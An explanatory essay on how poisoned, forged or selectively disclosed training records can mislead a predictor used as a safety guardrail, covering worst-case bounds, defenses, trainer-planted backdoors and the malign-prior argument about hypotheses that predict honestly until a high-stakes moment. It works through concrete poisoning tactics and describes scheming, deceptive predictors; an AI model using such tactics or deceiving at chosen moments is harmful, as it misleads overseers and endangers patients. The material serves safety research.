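In World B, an adversary who controls 10% of the dataset and can choose which records to change could rewrite every injury involving the old pump model as a safe installation. The dataset would then look just like an honest one from World A. A predictor that reported almost no risk would be describing its data correctly, but patients with old pumps would still get hurt.

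### How large the error can get

In these theorems, a learner's error is the share of questions it gets wrong or, if it outputs probabilities, the average probability it gives to the wrong answer. A predictor that reports 50% for the old model and is right about all other pumps has an error of 5%, because it gives the wrong answer a probability of 50% on 10% of installations.

The best-known bounds are η/(1 − η) for malicious noise and 2η for nasty noise. Both apply to learners that must answer yes or no. Pure predictors output probabilities, and *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that this lowers the best achievable error. The table shows the bounds and their values at a 1% contamination rate.

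| Adversary | Best error with yes-or-no answers | Best error with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η), or 1.01% | half of η/(1 − η), or 0.51% |
| Nasty noise | 2η, or 2% | 1.5η, or 1.5% |
| Nasty noise, when the learner knows how common each kind of question is | 2η, or 2% | η, or 1% |

The factor of two for nasty noise comes from another pair of worlds. Suppose they differ on 20% of the records. An adversary who controls 10% can rewrite half of the disputed records in either world, so they are evenly split in both. A yes-or-no learner is then wrong on 20% of the questions in one of the worlds, while a learner that answers 50% on the disputed questions has an error of 10% in both. If the learner doesn't know how common each kind of question is, the adversary can distort those frequencies too, which raises the best error to 1.5η.

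Blanc shows that a trustworthy sample of questions, without any answers, is enough to bring it back to η. For the hospital, this sample could be a reliable inventory of the pumps in use. The inventory contains no information about injuries, but an adversary would find it harder to exaggerate or hide how common the old model is.

These are worst-case limits. A learner with enough data can get arbitrarily close to them if some rule in the class it considers answers every question correctly and the class isn't too complex. The error then stays roughly proportional to the contamination rate, so an adversary who controls 1% of the data can't ruin the predictor's answers overall.

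But a low average error is a weak guarantee for a guardrail, because the theorems allow all of the error to fall on dangerous updates. If one proposed update in a hundred is dangerous, a predictor that calls every update safe has an error of only 1%.

The ability to choose which records to corrupt can also matter more for learners with limited computing time. Assuming standard cryptography, *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems in which a fast learner copes with malicious noise at some rate, but no fast learner reaches even 51% accuracy against nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate. The gap can be arbitrarily large, but it appears only when the learner has to succeed for one fixed mix of questions; the two kinds of noise are about equally hard to handle when the learner has to work for every mix. These problems were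 also designed to be hard, so ordinary data may not show the gap.

### A small share of everything, most of one topic

The bounds above limit how often a learner is wrong on average, but the pump vendor cares about only one answer. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) studies an adversary who sees the question first and then uses the whole budget on it. Error here means the chance that the next question is one the adversary can make the learner get wrong. The paper proves that the best achievable error is on the order of d × η, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of rules is. It equals the largest number of questions for which the class contains a rule to match each possible combination of answers.

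The proof that no learner can do better uses rare questions. For example, a million records might cover one common pump model and 100 rare ones, with each rare model appearing in 0.05% of the records, or about 500. An adversary with a contamination rate of 0.1% can replace 1,000 records, which is enough to rewrite everything the learner sees about any one rare model. The rare models together account for 5% of installations, so in one case out of twenty, the hospital is about to ask about a model for which the adversary could control all the evidence.

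In practice, adversaries may only be able to add records, but this can be enough to distort predictions on a topic that few people write about. Suppose 100 million records include 30 honest ones about updates to one pump model, and three of these report injuries. A vendor who adds 300 clean reports supplies 0.0003% of the dataset but 91% of the records about this pump. The recorded injury rate falls from 10% to 0.9%, which is below the hospital's threshold. Experiments are needed to determine how many records would change an actual language model's answer, but a small overall contamination rate is little reassurance on an obscure question.

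The bounds Hanneke and colleagues prove are loose. They guarantee an error of at most 42dη, while the adversary can always force an error of at least dη/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller. The upper bound is more than a thousand times the lower one. With a VC dimension d of 10 and a contamination rate η of 1%, the upper bound is 420%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of weights, so the upper bound doesn't guarantee any protection for a large language model. The lower bound doesn't show that such a model is easy to attack on ordinary data, because it uses a mix of questions chosen to be as difficult as possible.

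These results also assume that some rule is always right. In reality, the same update may injure one patient and not another. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that when no rule is always right, the best achievable extra error is about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and a contamination rate of 0.01%, that is 1%, or a hundred times the contamination rate. To achieve this bound, the learner has to randomize, for instance by taking a majority vote over a small random sample of the records. A deterministic learner does worse, because the adversary can look for cases where the evidence is almost evenly balanced and change the learner's answer. The hospital's rule has a similar weakness near its 1% threshold. If the honest estimate for an update is 1.1%, the vendor only has to lower it slightly to get the update approved.

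Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, studied linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary. On 15 public datasets, they looked for the smallest number of changed labels that would allow a classifier to give the attacker's preferred answer. In a dataset of handwritten digits, changing two labels out of thousands allowed a "0" to be classified as a "4". The attacker in this study can't add or remove records and doesn't know how the victim trains the classifier. The measure only establishes whether a suitable classifier exists, so ordinary training on the altered labels might not find it. Calculating the exact number is NP-complete, which means that no known efficient method always works, so the researchers calculated upper and lower bounds.

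### What defenses can guarantee

For measurements, the simplest defense is to use a statistic that extreme values can't move far. If an adversary adds ten forged readings to 100 honest readings from a flow meter, a single absurd number can shift the average by any amount, but the median will always lie between the 45th and 56th honest readings. This protection works as long as fewer than half the readings are forged, and the possible error shrinks as the contamination rate falls. It does little for yes-or-no records, because a forged "safe" is no more extreme than an honest one.

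If most of the data are bad, no method can reliably pick the right answer from the data alone. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) studies when a learner can still return a short list of answers that includes a good one. It also considers learners that have a small trusted dataset and a large untrusted one. In the two-worlds example, the list would contain both worlds, and a single trustworthy test on an old pump would decide between them.

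**Partition and vote.** Hanneke and colleagues split the data into groups, train a model on each, and take a majority vote. A poisoned record can affect only the model trained on its own group. With a million records and a contamination rate of 0.1%, their method makes 7,000 groups of about 143 records. The adversary's 1,000 records can contaminate at most 1,000 groups, or one in seven. On any input where fewer than a sixth of the models would have been wrong without the attack, fewer than a third are wrong after it, so the majority is still right. The overall error is at most six times that of a model trained on 143 clean records.

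The method also gives a certificate for each answer. If 100 models vote 60 to 40, the adversary has to change at least one record in each of ten groups to produce a tie, so nine changed records can't alter the result. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi had proposed certificates of this kind earlier. Balcan and colleagues point out that they show only that an answer is stable. A model that calls every update safe is perfectly stable, but it's useless for identifying unsafe updates.

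Partitioning is also less useful for obscure questions. If the million records included the 330 about the rare pump, at least 6,670 of the 7,000 models would be trained on no records about it. Neither the vendor's 300 reports nor the three honest reports of injuries could then have much influence on the vote. The defense works best where a small random sample of the data is enough to answer the question. Training thousands of separate language models would also be very expensive.

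**Certifying that an answer is correct.** Balcan and colleagues designed a learner that gives an answer together with the largest contamination rate at which the answer is certain to be right. It compares how well the best "harm" rule and the best "no harm" rule fit the data. Suppose the best "harm" rule disagrees with 80 of 1,000 records and the best "no harm" rule with five. If the adversary changed at most 79 records, the true rule disagrees with at most 79, so it can't be one that answers "harm". The learner therefore answers "no harm" and certifies that answer for contamination rates up to 7.9%. If both rules fit equally well, it abstains.

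The guarantee covers targeted attacks, and provably no other learner with the same guarantee can certify more questions. It requires the true rule to be among those the learner considers. In one example, the classifier is linear and each question is a list of nine numbers, or a point in nine dimensions. If the questions are spread evenly through a ball and the dataset is large, the learner can still certify its answers on over 80% of questions when 1% of the data is poisoned. But the uncertified share in the formula grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, and above about 230 dimensions the formula guarantees nothing.

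The user also needs a reliable limit on how many records the adversary controls. Suppose the update always injures patients with the rare pump, so all 30 honest records are labelled "harm", while the vendor's 300 are labelled "safe". If the rest of the data fit perfectly, the best "safe" rule disagrees with 30 records and the best "harm" rule with 300. The learner answers "safe" and certifies this against up to 299 bad records. The answer is wrong, but the certificate is still correct because the vendor planted 300. A hospital that suspects up to 1,000 bad records should ignore the answer and block the update. Certificates therefore suit guardrails, although an adversary could still block safe updates by making the learner abstain.

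**Certifying the training run.** *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates which networks could result from any permitted tampering with the data. If honest data would move a weight to 0.50 in the first step of training, and poisoned records could shift it by at most 0.01, the method continues with the range from 0.49 to 0.51. It does this for every weight at every step. If no network within the final ranges answers a question wrongly, then no permitted tampering can make the trained network get that question wrong.

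This approach doesn't require thousands of models, and it assumes that the adversary knows everything about the training process. The user specifies the attack in advance, either as a small change to each affected record or as a limited number of records with arbitrary content. The size of attack it tolerates depends on the network, the data and the training procedure. The certificate always holds for attacks within the specified limits, but the method can fail to certify a safe network because the calculated ranges include combinations of weights that no real attack could produce. These extra combinations can build up over a long training run.

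### Backdoors planted by the trainer

All these defenses assume that an honest developer runs the training and only the data are suspect. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues considered a dishonest trainer, such as a contractor who builds a model for a bank. They proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that such a trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of the model's answers can detect.

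The construction resembles a digital signature. The contractor uses a secret key to make small changes that give an input a valid signature, which activates the backdoor. Someone without the key has almost no chance of producing such an input, however many tests they run. For certain kinds of training, even an examiner with the full network and its training data provably can't efficiently tell whether the network has a backdoor.

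A malicious trainer has much more power than an attacker who can only supply data, because the trainer can set the weights directly. The proof therefore doesn't show that the pump vendor could plant an undetectable backdoor by publishing test reports. It is more relevant to LawZero's plan to fine-tune existing models, since whoever trained the original model might have planted a backdoor that LawZero couldn't find by testing.

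## How a Bayesian predictor weighs planted and selected records

A Bayesian predictor might do much better on ordinary data than the worst-case bounds suggest. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to make their predictor somewhat resistant to poisoning, and a few small calculations show when it does.

Suppose the hospital is considering a new process for sterilizing its pumps, which has a 20% prior chance of being dangerous. Each independent source says "safe" with probability 0.9 if the process is safe and 0.3 if it is dangerous. Ten "safe" reports bring the probability of danger down to

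(0.2 × 0.3^10) / (0.2 × 0.3^10 + 0.8 × 0.9^10) ≈ 0.000004,

or about 4 in a million. If one vendor wrote all ten reports under different names, this figure is badly wrong. Contextualization alone does not correct it, because the calculation already treats the reports as claims by fallible sources. The mistake is to treat them as ten independent claims.

### When more agreement means more danger

Now suppose the prior includes a 1% chance that all the reports come from a single campaign that calls the process safe whether or not it is dangerous.

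| Unanimous "safe" reports | Danger if sources are certainly independent | Danger with a 1% prior chance of a campaign | Probability of a campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 0.03% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 4 in a million | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 20 | under 1 in 10 billion | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| 50 | under 1 in 10^24 | 14% | 71% |

A campaign's reports contain no information about the process, so if there is a campaign, the probability of danger is still 20%. After ten reports, the probability of a campaign is 3.5%, so the probability of danger is 20% of that, or 0.7%. After fifty reports, the probability of a campaign is 71% and the probability of danger is 14%. The probability of a campaign rises because honest sources make mistakes. Even if the process is safe, there is only a 0.5% chance that fifty independent sources would all say so, whereas this campaign's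 reports always agree.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found the same pattern in police line-ups, using a 50% prior probability of guilt and error rates from eyewitness experiments. If 1% of line-ups are so biased that 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. The paper cites a rule in ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty.

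This kind of suspicion works better against careless campaigns than careful ones. With a 1% threshold, the hospital's guardrail would block the process after three unanimous reports, allow it after four to thirteen, and block it again from fourteen on. A vendor who understood this would stop at six, where the estimate is lowest. The prior probability of a campaign would have to be at least 2.2% to keep the estimate above 1% for any number of unanimous reports.

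### What the prior has to include

The vendor could also write a few unfavorable reports. Suppose the fifty reports consist of 45 "safe" and five "dangerous" ones, the average split from honest sources when the process is safe. If the only campaign in the prior is one that produces only "safe" reports, the five "dangerous" reports rule it out, and the probability of danger falls from 14% to about 1 in 10^18.

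A better prior would include campaigns that imitate honest disagreement. If the 1% applies to a campaign whose reports look exactly like honest reports about a safe process, the estimated probability of danger never falls below about 0.25%. But more reports can't help the predictor detect this campaign, because they would look the same with or without it. The campaign's prior probability would have to be at least slightly over 4% to keep the estimate above the hospital's threshold.

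Campaigns are probably more common when there is something to hide. If the prior probability of a campaign is 1% for a safe process but 10% for a dangerous one, the estimated probability of danger is 6.6% after ten unanimous reports and 62% after fifty. Bengio and colleagues argue that the guardrail becomes stricter when the posterior attributes the records to a malicious actor. But if campaigns are equally common for safe and dangerous processes, uncovering one can only return the estimate to the original 20%. The estimate goes higher only if the predictor also considers campaigns more likely when the process is dangerous.

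A predictor trained on much of the web could learn these numbers itself. It would find many accounts of exposed campaigns, from which it could infer how common campaigns are and how their authors write. This gives it an advantage over a system that takes repeated claims as true. But the exposed campaigns are the ones that failed, so the predictor may underestimate how well undetected ones imitate honest sources.

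Agreement can also make fake sources look more reliable. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, works through a case in which witnesses may be lying. When two witnesses agree, the probability that each is truthful goes up. When a third contradicts them, that probability is still 83% for the first two but 76% for the third, although all three started out equally credible. This is correct for independent witnesses, but a vendor's fake sources would support one another in the same way and discredit an honest source that disagreed. Crowdsourcing systems that infer how reliable each worker is and weight the answers accordingly have this weakness, and *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) studies attacks on them.

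A small error in the prior can therefore have a large effect. Moving one percentage point of prior probability to a campaign raises the danger after fifty reports from under 1 in 10^24 to 14%. *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2013) summarizes general results showing that, under certain conditions, arbitrarily small changes to the prior and the model can cause arbitrarily large changes in the posterior. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) gives an example in which one model produces an estimate of one half and an almost identical model produces one close to one. The second model differs mainly in making the exact data observed extremely improbable under most hypotheses. These worst cases don't show that every reasonable prior is fragile, but an adversary who chooses the data can look for the points where a nearly correct prior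 goes wrong.

The prior that Bengio and colleagues favor may initially give too little weight to a campaign, because it halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description. If a campaign takes 20 more bits to describe than independent sources do, its prior probability is about one in a million. The danger is 0.005% after fifty unanimous reports, and still only 0.9% after a hundred. The predictor would have to make up the difference with what it learns from other campaigns. Broad priors also give some weight to malign hypotheses, which fit the data so far but would produce harmful, wrong predictions at a chosen moment.

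### Forged names and misfiled claims

Contextualized records include the source, venue and date so the predictor can give reliable sources more weight. This makes trusted names worth forging. Suppose a respected laboratory reports "safe" with probability 0.99 if the process is safe and 0.02 if it is dangerous. One "safe" report in its name lowers the estimated probability of danger from 20% to 0.5%, a larger drop than three ordinary reports can produce. If the predictor allows a 5% chance that somebody forged the attribution, and a forger would always write "safe", the estimate falls only to 1.7% and the guardrail blocks the process.

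In the Scientist AI formalism, the posterior treats every record as true, so a record stating that the laboratory made the claim rules out a forgery. A more careful record would state only that a page at a certain address carried the laboratory's name on a certain date, which leaves open who wrote it. The predictor would then have to infer who wrote each page, but later evidence could expose a forgery.

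Errors in the contextualizer are more dangerous, because they can make the predictor treat the claim itself as certain. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and suggest data-quality checks to flag suspicious observations and more abstention where safety is critical. But a low error rate is little protection against someone who can keep trying. If the contextualizer mislabels one claim in a thousand as fact, and the vendor publishes 5,000 differently worded versions of its claim, the chance that at least one is accepted as fact is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or 99.3%. This assumes the errors are independent, but in practice they may follow a pattern, and a vendor who found a wording that is reliably mislabeled would need to publish only one page.

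### Twenty true successes

Now suppose the vendor runs 100 trials of the sterilization process, half of them succeed, and the vendor submits only 20 of the successes. A predictor with a uniform prior starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, it estimates the chance that the next trial succeeds as (s + 1)/(n + 2). If it treats the 20 records as an ordinary sample, it estimates 21/22, or about 95%, and gives only about a one in two million chance that the true rate is 50% or lower.

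Contextualization makes no difference here. The record "the vendor reported that trial 17 succeeded" names the right source, and trial 17 did succeed, but the correct estimate still depends on how the vendor chose the records.

| How the 20 successes reached the dataset | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| The vendor ran 20 trials and reported all of them | 95% |
| The vendor ran 100 trials and picked 20 successes | 60% |
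| The vendor ran 100 trials and reported every success | 21% |

If the vendor picked 20 successes, the records show only that at least 20 of the 100 trials succeeded. Every total from 20 to 100 is then equally likely, the average is 60, and the estimate is 61/102, or about 60%. This is still above the true 50%, but the predictor would rightly be very uncertain. More data does not help a predictor that ignores selection. If the vendor runs 10,000 trials and submits 2,000 successes, the naive estimate is 99.95%.

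The predictor doesn't need certainty about the selection rule. Suppose it assigns a 10% prior probability that the vendor picked 20 successes from 100 trials, and 90% that the records are an ordinary sample of 20. An ordinary sample would rarely have no failures, so the perfect record raises the probability of selection to 65%, and the estimated success rate falls to 72%.

The Scientist AI formalism has selection variables, which identify the statement that became each record. With a suitable prior, these variables would let the posterior reach the correct 60%. But the formalism treats them as exogenous, meaning its causal models have equations for facts about the world but none for how records enter the dataset. The prior therefore has to supply any link between a trial's result and its chance of being in the data, and Bengio and colleagues do not describe a prior that does so.

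A reasoner can safely ignore selection when the chance of receiving a given piece of evidence is the same under every possibility that the evidence leaves open. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random", and *Updating Probabilities* traces it to Heitjan and Rubin (1991). *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) gives an example where it fails. Someone rolls a die and announces either that the result is between 1 and 4 or that it is between 3 and 6, choosing at random when both are true. After the first announcement, the naive probability of a 3 is 1/4. The correct probability is 1/6, because a 3 would have led to the other announcement half the time. With these two announcements, no selection rule meets the condition.

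*Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* argues that the condition rarely holds and that the selection rule is often unknown or hard to model. It proposes conservative updating instead, which allows for every way the data could have gone missing. The vendor's 80 unreported trials could have had any result, so the estimated success rate becomes a range from 21% to 99%. A guardrail that acted on the low end of this range would block almost every product whose seller might have hidden results.

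Being able to choose which results to disclose can sometimes hurt a sender whose readers expect selection. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and disclose only some of the results. If the reader is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender would benefit from selecting, the sender always does worse than if it could bind itself to the one experiment. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) models a sender who drops some true observations and shows the rest to a reader who does not know how many there were. In both models the reader understands the sender's incentives, but a predictor would have to learn them from its data.

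### Attacks that delete or copy records

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, developed attacks on what they call an oblivious Bayesian, who does not consider that an adversary might exist. The attacker deletes some true records and duplicates others. Each record i gets a weight w_i, which is 0 if the attacker deletes it, 1 if it stays, and 2 if the attacker adds a copy. The posterior is then proportional to

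prior × (likelihood of record 1)^w_1 × (likelihood of record 2)^w_2 × …

The attacker estimates how the posterior would respond to a small change in each record's weight, and uses these estimates to decide which records to delete or copy. The method requires only samples from the posterior, so it works even when nobody can write the posterior down exactly.

One test used a trial of small loans to 16,560 Mexican businesses. The original estimate of the loans' effect on profits was −4.71, and the 95% credible interval, the range that contains 95% of the posterior probability, just included zero. After the attacker deleted or duplicated 20 records (0.12% of the data), the estimate rose to +6.28 and the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43. A policymaker might then expand the loan program instead of leaving it unchanged. Removing duplicates is not an adequate defense, because real datasets contain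 genuine duplicates and the attack also works with deletions alone.

*Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning* (Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas, 2026) studies attacks that target decisions directly. In one example, a regulator uses measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, from 919 Minnesota homes to decide whether a new home in Lake County needs work that costs 2,000. The model's expected health cost of doing nothing is 2,188, so the work is worthwhile. The attacker is not allowed to change any Lake County records, but deletes the records of seven homes in five other counties. The expected health cost falls to 1,976, so the regulator leaves the home as it is.

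The attack works because the model uses data from all counties to improve its estimate for each one. A language model shares information across topics in much more complicated ways, so a hospital that checks only the records about its own pumps could miss other records that changed the answer. Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was fairly close, like a guardrail's decision near its threshold. They also show that an attacker can increase a posterior's variance more than tenfold while barely moving its mean. Someone could use this to make a cautious guardrail block a competitor's safe product.

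Both papers assume the attacker has full knowledge of the data and the model, and both test models far smaller than a language model. However, in a test on Boston house prices, Carreau and colleagues found that the attack selected similar records under two different priors, so an attacker may not need to know the prior exactly. Neither paper tests an attack on a predictor that models how its records were selected, and Naveiro and colleagues leave defenses against poisoning to future work.

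### Robust posteriors and their cost

One defense is to temper the posterior, which means making it less confident by raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of one half, ten reports count as five, so ten "safe" reports about the sterilization process leave the probability of danger at 1 in 1,000 instead of 4 in a million. According to *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026), tempering helps when the model is wrong and its credible intervals are too narrow, but a single power cannot in general correct the intervals for every parameter.

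Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that would fit the model. Their coarsened posterior conditions on the two datasets being close, not identical. This is approximately a tempered posterior in which n records count as

1 / (1/n + 1/α)

records, where a smaller α allows for more corruption. The effective number of records never exceeds α. In their example, an experiment has a true success rate of 50%, but corruption shifts the recorded rate to 51%. With enough data, the ordinary posterior rejects the true rate almost completely. A coarsened posterior with an α of 1,250, which allows for shifts of about two percentage points, continues to favor it. If the recorded rate is 56%, the coarsened posterior rejects 50% too.

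The drawback is that some uncertainty remains however much data comes in. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023), which applies the method to time-series models, points out that coarsening is equivalent to shrinking the sample, so the intervals are too wide if the original model was about right. For the sterilization process, an α below about 2.9 would keep the danger above 1% for any number of unanimous reports, so the guardrail would block the process even if it were safe and a thousand honest laboratories had said so.

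Tempering also cannot replace missing records. With a power of one half, the vendor's 20 selected successes count as ten, and the estimated success rate falls only from 95% to 92%. *Synthetic likelihood in misspecified models* (2021) gives an example where tempering barely moves the posterior toward the value that fits best. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) cites earlier work where the choice of power did not meaningfully affect predictions in large samples.

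*Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) presents a more selective method, which estimates what share of the data is contaminated and flags the records that fit the model worst. It limits the influence of outliers without requiring a description of bad records. Its remaining bias depends on how much the bad records overlap with the data the model predicts. Like the median, it therefore handles absurd flow-meter readings but not forged "safe" reports or real successes picked from a hundred trials.

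## Hypotheses that predict well until the stakes are high

Robust posteriors limit the influence of records that fit badly, but they do not protect against malign hypotheses, which fit every record until they do harm. Some researchers argue that a broad prior contains many such hypotheses even before an adversary touches the data. Planted records can then give these hypotheses more weight.

### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

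The argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. A program L bits long gets a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight, as in the prior that Bengio and colleagues favor. To predict what follows 0101, the predictor adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with 01010, does the same for 01011, and compares the totals. If the totals were 0.03 and 0.01, the probability of a 0 would be 75%. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but it comes with a strong guarantee.

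Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the process that really generates the data. Count the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities at every step. Then

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K.

For a true process of 1,000 bits, the limit on total expected squared error is about 347, however long the predictor runs. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the same bound in terms of the weight of the true process. A true process of K bits has a weight of 2^−K, so the predictor gives any data at least 2^−K times the probability that the true process gives it. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that knows the true process by at most K × ln 2 on average. At each step, the expected excess log loss is at least twice the expected squared error, so the total expected squared error is at most (K × ln 2)/2. *Optimality of Universal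 Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* extends this to other Bayesian mixtures, where the limit on expected excess log loss is ln(1/w) and w is the prior weight of the true process.

Over ten million predictions, a total of 347 averages about 0.00003 per prediction, but the bound does not control when the errors happen. Suppose the predictor gives a probability of 1% to something that the true process makes certain. That mistake uses 6.6 bits of the 1,000-bit budget, so there is room for about 150 such mistakes, and an adversary may need only one. Hutter (1999), in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, proved that the number of errors is finite whenever a predictor that knows the true process would make finitely many. Those errors can still include one made when the stakes are high.

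Commenters on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) disagreed about this point. One defended a computable version of Solomonoff induction because it has the same kind of error bound. Another answered that a hypothesis with goals can predict very well on average, stay far inside the bound, and choose when to be wrong. It could also make false predictions about options that nobody is likely to take. This is a serious gap for a guardrail, because if a hypothesis falsely predicts that a safe pump update will injure patients, the hospital blocks the update and never sees the outcome that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

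### The malign prior argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a 2016 blog post that hypotheses of this kind may dominate Solomonoff's prior. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) is the standard exposition. Xu starts with an imaginary programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write a long program in it is to call an interpreter for an ordinary language and write the rest there. The shortest program that predicts our data may likewise take a detour, through a different universe whose inhabitants are predicting ours. The argument needs five premises:

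1. Very short programs can generate universes with intelligent life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Xu guesses that the rules, a starting pattern and an instruction for reading out one cell take about 16 bytes together, and puts the plausible range for such universes at 10 to 1,000 bytes.
2. Some inhabitants want to influence other universes, and realize that people there may use Solomonoff's prior to make decisions.
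3. They can control what their program outputs, by working out which parts of their universe a short program would read and then writing data there.
4. They can predict our data well enough to match it up to an important decision, and then change the next prediction.
5. Programs of this kind outweigh the programs that describe our world directly.

Xu argues that a program can predict honestly and then turn harmful without containing an instruction to switch. The program only specifies a universe, and the inhabitants decide to switch, so their plan adds nothing to the program's length. This is Xu's reply to the natural objection that such a program must be longer than one that stays honest.

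The fifth premise is the most doubtful. A direct hypothesis has to specify our laws of physics and then pick out one sensor among all the places in the universe where data could come from. A malign program has less to specify, because its simulated inhabitants only care about places where somebody uses the prior for an important decision. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits them, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Concentrating on those cases reduces what the malign program has to specify by 30 to 40 bits. It needs to be only 6.6 bits shorter than the best direct hypothesis to get 99% of their combined weight, so an error of ten bits in these guesses can reverse the conclusion.

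### Do they outweigh ordinary physics?

Michael Cohen, who later co-wrote the Scientist AI paper, disputed the third premise in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"* (2021). He argued that a program's instructions for producing output are separate from the rules that run its universe, so the inhabitants have no evidence about which part of their world the program reads. For a small machine with 80 output instructions, each of three possible kinds, they would face 3^80 possibilities. Cohen concluded that they could not deliberately steer the output, and that sensible agents would not spend resources trying.

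Christiano answered in the comments that a camera on Earth is also a very odd thing for a program to read out, so the direct hypothesis has the same difficulty. The inhabitants can also write to many places at once, and they don't have to commit their whole civilization. Acting on the plan with a probability of 1% loses them less than 7 bits. If they start with a thousandfold advantage over the direct hypothesis, halving that advantage only reduces their share of the posterior from 99.9% to 99.8%. But Christiano called the conclusion tentative and conceded that the argument fails if no civilization reasons this way.

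Wyeth first rejected the argument but later took it more seriously. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume that its data come from a sensor attached to a computer rather than from the inside of a star, so it has to use bits to specify a fact that anyone running a predictor already knows. Describing that fact takes fewer bits in a universe full of intelligent life. Still, that universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly, have a great deal of computing power and contain beings who care about influencing ours. The hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice.

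That loss of weight may be slow. Suppose a family of malign hypotheses is spread evenly over 100 important moments, and each hypothesis predicts interference at one of them. After 50 uneventful moments, the family has lost half its weight, which is only one bit. But the spread also makes the family less dangerous, because only one in 50 of the remaining hypotheses predicts interference at the next moment.

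Nobody can calculate the length of the shortest program for our universe or for a hostile one, so both sides rely on guesses about these lengths. The argument is good evidence that Solomonoff's prior has no built-in protection against malign hypotheses, but much weaker evidence that those hypotheses would dominate the predictions.

### Limited computation and trained networks

In *Am I Confused About the Malign Universal Prior Argument?* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist objects that the simulated agents cannot compute Solomonoff's prior either, so although they can influence it, they can't work out which influence they want. They could simulate somebody using a practical approximation, but anyone who needs an answer in reasonable time would favor fast programs. A program that runs a whole universe, in which life evolves and then simulates other universes, is short but extremely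 slow.

Xu discusses a "speed prior", which also penalizes each program by the logarithm of its running time. The penalty for a program that takes 10^30 steps would be about 100 bits, far more than the 30 to 40 bits that the agents gain by concentrating on important decisions. However, a program that simulates our own universe from the beginning would get a similar penalty. As a commenter on Wyeth's post pointed out, a time limit usually rules out the true physical hypothesis too. That leaves shortcuts and approximations, and the error bound then compares the predictor only with the best of those.

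A reply to nostalgebraist compares a malign hypothesis to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government decides whom to trust, and exploit that, without simulating the government. The commenter accepted that a predictor making perfect use of its computing power could not contain a better predictor, but real algorithms are not that efficient. Limited computation therefore probably rules out hypotheses that simulate entire universes, but it doesn't rule out more efficient hypotheses with goals.

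The worry also does not depend on Solomonoff's prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi imagines an honest oracle that must predict whether a president will later approve of going to war with aliens. The oracle calculates that simulations of such moments, which take little compute, outnumber real ones, so it is probably in a simulation. It then predicts whatever the most likely simulators would show it, and the humans make a disastrous decision. Matolcsi admits that this probably won't matter in the intermediate term, and that acting on an oracle's predictions is dangerous for more ordinary reasons.

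According to Xu, Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review published with Xu's post, agrees that it could carry over to them. In Kosoy's view, the attack needs a bias toward simple explanations, hypotheses stated in terms of the system's own observations, and enough reasoning power to work out what simulators would want. But developers train a network by improving it in small steps, rather than by comparing all short programs. If a network had only partly learned to scheme and misjudged when to give a false answer, its training loss would rise, so training would tend to weaken the scheming. These arguments are all theoretical, without experiments on trained networks.

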